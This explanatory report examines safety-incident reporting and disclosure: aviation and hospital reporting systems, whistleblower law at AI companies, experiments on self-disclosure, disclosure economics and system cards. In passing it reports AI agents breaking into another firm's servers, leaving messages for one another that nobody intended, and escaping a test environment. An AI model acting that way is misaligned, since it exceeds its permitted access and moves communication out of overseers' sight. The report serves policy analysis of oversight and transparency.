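Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, whereas European law requires aviation workers to report and protects them when they do. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report certain kinds of safety occurrence within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. The employer may not penalise staff for what they reported, and governments must not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they know about only from the report.

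The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The wording is from Britain's version of the law, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, which also requires each organisation to consult staff representatives and adopt its own just-culture rules. The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still charge a controller after a serious event. According to *Procedural justice for all*, scholars have long argued that the prospect of criminal proceedings deters professionals from reporting.

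### What happened in Denmark

Denmark made two opposite changes to the confidentiality of aviation safety reports, which give some idea of how much confidentiality matters. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to reveal what the reports said. Operators protested, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

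In 2000, the head of the Danish controllers' association said on national television that her members were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together, because they feared punishment. Prosecutors had charged controllers over such events. In May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law that made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. It gave immunity to anyone who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. It also made breaching a reporter's confidentiality an offence.

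Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, wrote the original account of the results, published in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003). Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours of the new system and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. Nørbjerg warned that these totals are not directly comparable, because controllers now had to report many kinds of event that they could previously ignore. He preferred to compare losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because controllers had to report these both before and after the change. They had reported about 15 a year under the old system, and were reporting 40 to 50 a year two years into the new one.

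Reports of the same kind of event therefore roughly tripled. A year later, the Global Aviation Information Network repeated the figures of 980 and 15 without Nørbjerg's warning, so its readers would think reporting had risen 65-fold.

Immunity was probably not the only cause of the increase. Naviair's management wrote to every controller in support of the new system, and its investigators held briefings to answer controllers' doubts. Controllers could also now be fined for not reporting. Reports in the flight-safety category, which covers operational events of the kind that pilots had previously reported, rose less, by a little over 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Dekker and Laursen write that all systems that moved to confidentiality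 saw a huge increase in reports, but one of the two examples they cite is Nørbjerg's work, so their claim rests partly on the same evidence.

American air traffic controllers also began to report more when the terms for reporting changed. They sent 8,077 reports directly to NASA from 2001 to 2011, but 8,474 in 2010 alone through a newer voluntary programme with its own review committees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The FAA, which employs the controllers, runs that programme, so sending reports to an outside body may matter less than having terms that staff trust.

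The Danish reports seem to have improved safety as well. They revealed a risk of aircraft straying onto runways, and further analysis found that it came mainly from leisure flyers at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures for such events in private aviation rise from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fall to 9 in 2006. A general loss of interest in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year on average.

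### Disclosure and apology in hospitals

Hospitals resemble AI companies more than airlines do in that the institution that made the mistake usually holds most of the evidence. For a long time, hospitals' lawyers usually advised them to say little and defend any claim. The University of Michigan's health system began to do the opposite in 2001. When staff or patients reported an injury, the hospital investigated whether the care had been reasonable. If it had not, the hospital told the patient, apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If it had, the hospital explained why and was prepared to defend itself in court. The hospital also used what it learned to change how staff worked.

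Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. After the program was implemented, the average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

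Openness did not bring the surge in claims that lawyers feared, but the study cannot show how much of the fall in claims was due to openness. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in its later years. The university also employed its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could decide to pay without persuading anyone else. A hospital with independent doctors and several insurers would find that much harder.

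A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), addressed the first of these problems by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar programme with others that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably more reliable.

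An apology may achieve little without the rest of the programme. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that they made lawsuits more likely for doctors who do not regularly perform surgery.

An AI company could borrow Michigan's approach when its model harms an outsider, such as when an agent breaks into another firm's servers. The approach would be less useful for a test in which nobody was hurt, since there is no injured party to tell. Claim rates measure what patients do, so they cannot show whether nurses and doctors became more willing to report their own or their colleagues' errors.

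### What protects staff at AI companies

A pilot who writes to NASA is often admitting a mistake and fears the regulator. Some AI staff are in the same position. Whoever left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet made the sort of error that a "just culture" is meant to encourage people to report. But a safety researcher is often reporting an employer's decision, such as releasing a model too early or leaving a bad result out of a system card. The researcher fears losing a job, shares or a reference, and a regulator's promise to waive a fine would not help.

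SB 53 addresses this second case. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from adopting contracts or policies that prevent them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's frontier AI rules. Employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to dismiss them anyway.

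Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. The monthly updates partly match the feedback that Naviair gave its controllers, which Nørbjerg's investigators considered essential.

California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds something alarming must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Most bad test results don't involve illegal conduct or reach the threshold for catastrophic risk, so many of the people who see them have no clear protection. The AI law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

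Contractors are not covered either, although AI companies often pay outsiders to attack their models before release. The good-faith clause in the House's draft defence bill would cover contractors, but only for military work. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover them more widely. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which lawmakers extended to breaches of the AI Act, already protects people who work for contractors and subcontractors.

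Contracts can silence staff even where the law protects them. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back such shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. The following month current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to give up such agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and tolerate public disclosure if other routes failed.

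Some companies have since made promises in writing. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In its safety policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Because a company can rewrite its own policy, staff may reasonably trust a statute more.

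### What departing staff said in 2026

Several safety staff resigned publicly in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left the same company in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of extinction risk above 10 per cent within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

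By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

These statements drew attention to the companies, but investigators can do little with a general judgment of an employer. They need a date, a model version and the logs, and former staff can no longer access the logs. Dropping a non-disparagement clause lets former staff give an opinion, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement may still prevent them from giving the details behind it. Companies would learn more from the same people if staff had a reporting channel they trusted while still employed.

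### Whether confidentiality protects the wrong people

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it can hide a pattern from the public and spare a company the blame it deserves. In finance, for example, banks and trading firms report AI failures to their regulators, but the reports rarely become public, according to Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025) in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*. Investors and rival firms cannot learn from failures they don't hear about. When the researchers searched public incident databases in December 2024, several algorithmic-trading incidents were missing, although the news or regulators' websites had already covered them.

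When the Danish authority had to open its files, it kept receiving about half as many reports as before. This supports confidentiality, but not the usual argument that nobody would report without it. We do not know which reports stopped, but people presumably held back the ones that embarrassed them most, and those are often the most useful.

A reporting system can protect a reporter's identity without keeping the company's safety problems secret. Naviair's investigators could give a reporter's name to management only in cases of lack of proficiency, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Even then, the employer could retrain a controller or remove them from duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment. The public received regular anonymised summaries. The first made Danish aviation look unsafe in the press, and Nørbjerg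 remarked that the safest companies will at first look like the most dangerous because they collect the most reports.

In a separate programme, the FAA offers leniency to companies by forgoing civil penalties if an operator detects its own violations and promptly discloses them. FAA's *AC 121-37B* (2023) justifies this as an incentive for operators to find and correct their own failures. This leniency is easier to defend than simple secrecy, because the company must report its violations to the regulator to receive it. California's exemption of incident reports from its public-records law is more open to objection, since it hides the company's account from the public whether or not any employee needed protection.

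### How far the aviation model fits

AI companies could copy aviation's reporting forms and deadlines fairly easily, but would find it harder to keep the people who report anonymous. NASA receives reports from people at a great many airlines, airports and control centres, so removing a name usually hides the person. There are so few frontier developers that a report without names could still identify the company, as California's yearly summaries might, and colleagues could probably guess which team it came from. The evidence could also expose sensitive information, since an AI agent's logs may contain private messages, code and details of internal tools. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

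To get around this in finance, Gupta and colleagues suggest that regulators publish percentages instead of trading volumes and leave out dates. They tested the method only on 2,999 synthetic incidents. It might reveal trends across many firms, but without dates nobody could reconstruct what a company knew at each stage.

Aviation also has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including the names of the airline and the aircraft. ASRS can keep its sources secret because it passes accidents to the Board. AI has no permanent equivalent, although a company may invite outside investigators, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. If a confidential channel were the only official one, the objection about hidden patterns would be much stronger for AI than for aviation.

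Airlines also fly many of the same types of aircraft, so each gains when a competitor's mechanic reports a fault in a type they share. AI laboratories build their own models and have more reason to treat a failure as a trade secret. But they share some testing methods, software and weaknesses, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. United's pilots might have given TWA's pilots that kind of warning in 1974. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to deliver such warnings within days, with enough technical detail for other laboratories to check for the same fault, even if readers could guess where the reports came from.

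## Deciding whether to disclose before someone else does

When no law requires a company to report a bad result, it can publish the result itself or hope that nobody else does. Researchers who study public relations call the first option "stealing thunder". Experiments mostly favour it, but evidence from share prices is mixed. Neither kind applies well to a result the company could probably keep secret for good.

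### Experiments on self-disclosure

The tactic comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer reveals a damaging fact about a client before the other side can use it. In 2005 Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen tested it for organisations in crisis. Their study is one of about ten in which people judged a wrongdoer who owned up more kindly than one exposed by a third party, according to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024).

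Vaughan-Johnston's team ran six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about Brian Wallace, an invented politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. In one version an oversight committee revealed this, and in another Wallace revealed it himself. In three more versions, Wallace revealed it and also explained why he was coming forward (he did not want to break the public's trust), how he had found the problem (his team had investigated at length), or both. He returned the money in every version.

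On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated Wallace's trustworthiness at 3.76 when the committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 if he also said why he was disclosing it and 5.73 if he said how he had found it. Giving both explanations did no better than giving one. His credibility rating rose less, from 4.34 to 4.90 when he disclosed the donation without explanation, and a rise that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

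The researchers then pooled all six experiments, including those that had not worked individually. This is the closest there is to a meta-analysis of self-disclosure, though it covers only one team's work. Self-disclosure improved trustworthiness, credibility and perceived expertise, with correlations of 0.13, 0.09 and 0.08. The largest of these accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The researchers report the same correlation, 0.13, for the extra trust gained by adding an explanation, and conclude that explaining roughly doubles the benefit. But the test statistics beside those figures are 6.97 for self-disclosure and about 3.6 for each explanation, so the extra gain was probably closer to half the gain from self-disclosure alone.

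Even a small gain is useful to an organisation that doesn't yet know much about the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found in earlier work that detailed confessions earn more credit than vague ones, but communications staff often hold back detail at first because they expect to have to change it. A company usually knows on the first day how it found a problem and why it is publishing it. A laboratory could say that it found the behaviour in a routine search of its logs and is disclosing it because other laboratories may have the same fault. This works only if the explanation is flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues do not expect a benefit if the company found the fault by luck or came forward because an employee had threatened to expose it.

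### Who benefits, and when

*Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which consumers trusted a company more, rated it more highly and chose it more often when it disclosed bad news itself than when a third party disclosed it first. Self-disclosure helped companies that already had a poor reputation but made no difference for well-regarded ones.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad, Laar and Hegner, 2018) is compatible with this result, although it appears to show the opposite. Its 273 Dutch participants placed more trust in companies with a good reputation that disclosed their own crisis than in companies with a bad reputation that did the same. The study compared how much trust the two kinds of company ended up with, and a respected company can end up with more trust without having gained anything by disclosing the crisis first.

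Two studies also disagree about whether self-disclosure works better than waiting when a product has harmed people, and this disagreement is harder to explain. Beldad and colleagues found that it does. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018), which tested 180 Dutch participants, found no advantage in that kind of crisis, only in one caused by immoral conduct. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, which appeared in the same year. Both samples were small and divided among several versions of the story, so one of the results may be due to chance.

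Readers also give less credit for disclosure when they suspect a motive. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) reports an experiment in which self-disclosure helped only when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Participants already attached to the brand responded better to the disclosure than others did.

Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, found the same suspicion when they asked 286 Koreans for their views in their own words. Some dismissed self-disclosure as one more selfish tactic because they distrusted all corporations. In a follow-up experiment with 426 people, participants still judged a company's ethics more favorably when it disclosed the crisis itself than when it waited, but the company gained credibility only if it followed the disclosure with good remedial action.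 Culture may matter too. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective everywhere.

### The chance that nobody finds out

Nearly all these experiments compare a company that discloses with one that someone else exposes. A company deciding whether to disclose also faces the possibility that the result never comes out.

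Suppose a company loses an amount of trust *D* if it discloses a result and a larger amount *E* if someone else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. A company that stays silent then loses *qE* on average, so one that cares only about its reputation will disclose if *q* is greater than *D/E*. If *D* is 8 and *E* is 10, silence loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 80 per cent. The experiments measure the gap between *D* and *E*, but not the ratio. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues deliberately left out a group that read about no wrongdoing, so nobody can tell from their figures how much trust Wallace lost by confessing.

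This is a serious limitation for internal AI tests, which outsiders are unlikely to discover. There are still two reasons to disclose. First, the experiments probably understate *E*, because when a third party revealed the wrongdoing, it was usually unclear whether the wrongdoer had known and kept quiet. A leaked test report with a date on it would make that clear. Second, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Krylova and others on job applicants with past misconduct, in which people gave more credit for a confession when the misconduct would probably never have come to light. A laboratory that publishes a result outsiders could not have found may therefore gain more than these averages suggest.

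The calculation also covers only the company's interests. Other laboratories that use the same faulty test software need the warning whether or not sending it helps the company's reputation.

### Product recalls and share prices

Researchers can use recalls to study financial losses at real companies, usually through an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use that to predict the return on the days around the announcement, and attribute the difference between the actual and predicted returns to the news.

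In 2009, Chen, Ganesan and Liu applied this method to American recalls of consumer products. They called a recall proactive if the company had found the defect itself and acted before any reported injury or official order, and passive otherwise. *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2012) reports that the 24 proactive recalls in the 2009 study were followed by an abnormal fall of 0.6 per cent, while the 65 passive ones were followed by a rise of 0.38 per cent that was not statistically significant. Shareholders appeared to lose more when companies acted early, and Chen, Ganesan and Liu suggested that investors took a proactive recall as a sign that the company expected large losses.

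Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in China. They studied 42 recalls between 2002 and 2011, and share prices fell further after the 23 passive ones than after the 19 proactive ones. But the evidence is weak. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it could just as well be due to the type of product, since all of the proactive recalls came from carmakers and all but one of the passive ones came from food, drug and electronics companies. Older American studies disagree with each other. Davidson and Worrell found in 1992 that recalls ordered by the government cost shareholders more than voluntary ones, and Rupp found in 2001 that they did not.

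The effect of a voluntary recall on shareholders may also change with time. In *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017) examined 280 car industry recalls from 2005 to 2015, measuring both long-term returns and those in the days after the announcement. Texas A&M University (2017), where two of the researchers worked, reported that starting a recall voluntarily and doing careful repair work afterwards both reduced shareholders' long-term losses. A company that judged its decision by the first two days of trading could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

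### Why investors and the public may disagree

In the experiments, everyone reads about the same offence and only who reveals it changes, so participants have little to judge except the character of the person who confesses. Investors, by contrast, do not know how bad the defect is but know that the company does, so the decision to recall gives them a clue about the size of the problem.

A voluntary recall can be a good or a bad sign to investors. Zhao and colleagues reason that a company can be open about a small fault because it can repair every affected item, whereas one with a severe and widespread fault will wait until a regulator forces it to act. On that reasoning, a voluntary recall is reassuring. But an investor might also think that no company would choose to pay for a recall unless it had seen something alarming in its files. Both guesses are sensible, and which one prevails probably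 depends on how common recalls are and how strict the regulator is.

Customers and shareholders also want different things. A customer may admire a company for an honest and expensive recall and keep buying from it for years, while a shareholder who plans to sell next week sees only the expense. A fall in the share price doesn't prove that disclosure was a mistake. If the defect would have come out anyway, disclosure made the loss happen sooner, and people who bought shares in the meantime paid a fairer price.

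Managers may suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects, according to a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). Similarly, the person who decides whether to publish an AI model's bad test results may be the one who approved the model.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a more general argument for disclosure in 1981. Suppose every firm has a safety result between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), all results in this range are equally likely, and a firm may publish its result or say nothing but cannot lie. If every firm is silent, outsiders will assume each has the average result, 0.5. Every firm above 0.5 will then publish to show that it is better than that. The firms that remain silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average of the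 silent group falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a firm with the worst possible result has no reason to publish.

Economists call this "unravelling". *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Smith for students at Stanford University, gives a short proof. If firms with results below some cut-off stay silent, the average result among them is below that cut-off. A firm exactly at the cut-off would therefore do better to publish, so no cut-off above the worst result can last.

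This argument, which would make disclosure laws unnecessary, fails in practice partly because publishing can be costly, for instance when the details help competitors or attackers. Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost *c* to the argument in 1983. A firm at the cut-off *T* is then indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with *T − c*, and staying silent, which gives it the average for silent firms, *T*/2 in this example. That gives *T* = 2*c*. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.1 on the scale, firms with results below 0.2 stay silent.

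### When outsiders do not know whether there is a result

In 1985, Ronald Dye found another gap in the argument that applies directly to AI testing. Outsiders may not know whether a firm has a result at all. A firm that never ran the test is also silent and cannot prove that it has nothing to hide, so outsiders can't tell it apart from a firm that is hiding a bad result.

Let *p* be the chance that the firm holds a result, as in Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, a later paper that restates the model. A firm with a result publishes it if it is at least *T*. An outsider who hears nothing has to weigh two explanations:

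- The firm has no result. This happens with probability 1 − *p*, and the best guess about its safety is then the overall average, ½.
- The firm has a result below *T* and is hiding it. This happens with probability *pT*, and the best guess is then *T*/2.

The outsider's estimate of a silent firm is the average of the two guesses, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pT* × *T*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

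A firm whose result is exactly *T* must gain nothing by switching from silence to publication or back, so this estimate has to equal *T*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution simplifies to

*T* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]

When *p* is 0.5, √(1 − *p*) is 0.707, and 0.707 ÷ 1.707 is 0.41. When *p* is 0.9, √(1 − *p*) is 0.316, and 0.316 ÷ 1.316 is 0.24. The same equation gives 1 − √(1 − *p*) as the share of silent firms that are hiding something.

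| Chance that the firm holds a result | It stays silent if the result is below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

With *p* at 0.5, outsiders treat a firm with the worst possible result as if it had scored 0.41. This lowers the rating of firms that never ran the test, which would otherwise be 0.5.

### What this means for compulsory testing

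A law that requires firms to run a test, and lets the public know that they ran it, pushes *p* towards 1. Staying silent about the results then looks worse, so firms publish more of them even if no rule requires it.

The rule also has to be close to complete. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 still lets a firm hide the worst quarter of its possible results. The cut-off depends on the square root of the chance that the firm has no result, so regulators must make that chance very small to bring the cut-off close to zero. A testing rule with a few broad exemptions would lose much of its effect, because any silent firm might be exempt.

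If a government requires tests but keeps the list confidential, the public's estimate of *p* hardly changes, because that estimate depends on what outsiders know. California's SB 53 informs the public better about newly released models, whose summaries are public and show that a result exists, than about models in internal use, whose summaries go only to the state.

The model also assumes a single test with a single result. But a laboratory can run twenty tests and publish the best five, and readers who see five good results may not think to ask about the others. A useful rule would specify the tests or require developers to register each one before running it.

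Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards that a company withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that if investors learn bad news from another source and managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers probably had that information all along. Similarly, an AI company that answers a critic's alarming finding with its own milder test results, dated months earlier, reveals that it had withheld them.

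The option to delay disclosure complicates the decision further. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. In its example, a drug company that need not publish trial results promptly must consider what it may learn next before it decides what to publish now. A laboratory that expects to fix a fault within weeks has a similar reason to withhold the result that shows the fault and publish the one obtained after the fix, which leaves the original failure out of the record.

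In Dye's 2013 model, firms that are legally required to publish important information still weigh the cost of compliance against the chance of being caught. Higher damages can make them withhold more. Investors who buy shares during the silence expect compensation if the truth emerges, so they pay more for the shares of silent firms, which makes silence more attractive. This result depends on how damages are paid under American securities law, and would not apply to a fixed fine. Dye's finding about the threshold for what counts as important may apply more widely. If the threshold is high, raising it further can lead firms to disclose more, because investors become more suspicious of firms that stay silent. Hardly any test result meets California's definition of an incident, so nobody should be reassured by the absence of a report there.

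### How people read silence in practice

All of this assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver or say nothing. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed that the hidden information was better than it was. Senders expected this, accurately on average, so withholding bad news was a sound strategy.

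Receivers remained too trusting unless the players got repeated feedback. People can get such feedback about a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene rating by eating there, but they almost never find out what an unpublished AI test showed.

According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, one of the study's lessons for policy is to help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, that could mean a standard list of tests in every system card, with either the result, "not run", or "run, result not published" beside each test. Readers would then not have to spot missing tests themselves. A company that wrote "not run" beside a test it had run would be making a false statement, which is riskier than leaving the test out.

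Smith notes, however, that managers often disclose bad news, and more often than these models can explain. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure.

### The lawyers' case for waiting

*How to tell the crisis* (2025), a study of companies that disclose their own legal violations, describes a well-established conflict between a company's lawyers and its crisis team. Communications advisers urge quick and full disclosure, while lawyers worry that a spokesperson's words could hurt the company in court.

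Lawyers have good reasons to be cautious about early public statements. An opponent can usually quote a company's public statement against it, and an early statement is more likely to contain mistakes. If the company names one cause and later finds another, the first version may look like an attempt to mislead. A statement that blames a contractor may bring a second lawsuit, and one that describes a weakness may help someone exploit it. The company might also confess to something it did not do while the facts are unclear. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues accept that when an accusation rests on weak evidence, denial may sometimes serve the accused better than confession, at least for a while.

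Disclosure therefore has a cost, as in Verrecchia's model, but here the cost grows as the result gets worse. A firm risks little by publishing a mildly embarrassing result, but may face ruinous claims if it discloses that its model injured somebody. Legal advice thus tends to stop firms from publishing the results that outsiders most need.

Staying silent also has legal risks. The US securities rule 10b-5 forbids making false statements to investors or leaving out an important fact if the omission makes other statements misleading. A company that has told investors its models stay within their limits, and then learns from a test that one doesn't, may be safer correcting the claim than leaving it alone. The hospital programmes in Michigan and Massachusetts are also evidence against the lawyers' fear of a flood of claims, since neither led to one.

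Much of the conflict goes away once the company separates what happened from why it happened. Lawyers object mainly to statements about cause and fault, which are also the most likely to be wrong in the first week. Without accepting blame, a company can say that a test went outside its limits on a certain date, how it found out, whom it has told and what it has not yet established. The Wallace experiments suggest that such a statement earns some trust, since the added explanations gave readers no new facts about the donation itself. A company can reasonably hold back a theory of the cause until somebody has checked it, but it has much less justification for hiding the event, especially from people who could still protect themselves.

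A company that waits may also lose the chance to disclose first. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

*How to tell the crisis* favors openness. In its experiment, self-disclosure affected people's attitudes toward the company and their willingness to invest by changing how severe they thought the violation was and how angry it made them. The effect also depended on the company's record of social responsibility. But a company's lawyers are paid to limit legal penalties, and the study can't show that disclosing a violation leads to smaller penalties.

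### AI laboratories and armies

In most of this research, people read one short story about an invented company and rated it minutes later. An AI laboratory's most important readers are officials, researchers and business customers, who will read many of its statements over several years and can compare them. They probably care less about tone than students do, and more about whether the last disclosure proved accurate. An effect as small as the one in the Cardiff experiments could easily disappear among such readers, or it could accumulate over many statements.

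Lee's finding about persuasive intent is a particular problem for AI companies. If a laboratory announces that its model broke out of a test environment, many readers will suspect it of advertising the model's capabilities, a suspicion that a carmaker announcing faulty brakes does not face. Investors may even treat the laboratory's announcement as good news. The economic models do not account for this because they place every result on one scale from bad to good. A laboratory might therefore readily publish frightening evidence of what its model can do, but be slower to publish a dull failure, such as a monitoring system that nobody had switched on.

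Reputation also affects who has a reason to disclose. If Fennis and Stroebe are right, a laboratory that the public already distrusts has the most to gain by disclosing first, and a well-regarded one gains nothing in reputation, so the industry cannot rely on self-interest to get its most trusted members to disclose their results.

Armies differ even more from consumer brands, because a citizen who loses faith in an army cannot switch to another and there is no share price to fall. Enemies also see what an army discloses, and will use whatever they learn. *Response Type Impact on Organizational Credibility in the Wake of Negative News*, a paper on the American armed forces, says the military has traditionally disclosed little or nothing. It argues that saying as much as security allows will improve public opinion of the forces, but this is the hypothesis it sets out to test, and it is based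 largely on research on civilian organisations.

Dye's model probably applies to armies better than the experiments do, because it works the same way when the silent party has a result but is not free to publish it. An army may lawfully keep many test results secret, including good ones, so outsiders can learn very little from its silence. An embarrassing result can stay hidden among the properly classified ones, and requiring the army to run more tests would not reveal it. Legislators with security clearances are better placed because they can ask for a list of every test and then for whatever is missing from it.

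## Putting unwelcome test results into a developer's safety documents

A company that decides to publish a bad test result usually puts it in the model's system card, a document the company writes about its own product. The result appears there among dozens of others. How much readers learn depends on the details the company includes and on whether the card comes out before they start using the model.

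### What the documents contain

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model, giving its intended uses and test results. These documents have since become much longer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's newest models, does not discuss cheating until page 92. Earlier chapters cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For these dangers Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and assesses the model against them.

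OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics, but also has sections on whether the model respects warnings, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether agents send each other messages that nobody intended. OpenAI probably added the section on messages because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents had left messages for one another.

Some companies also publish risk reports. A system card describes one model or a small family of models, whereas in a risk report the company argues how dangerous its models are with its safeguards in place. A risk report doesn't have to be published alongside a model release.

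Outside testers supply some of the evidence in these documents. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people want) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. Google's report has passages on independent testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks.

A card usually comes out at about the same time as its model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, and the model launched that month. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and the company's post on its safety followed 13 days later. Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the timing depended mostly on voluntary promises.

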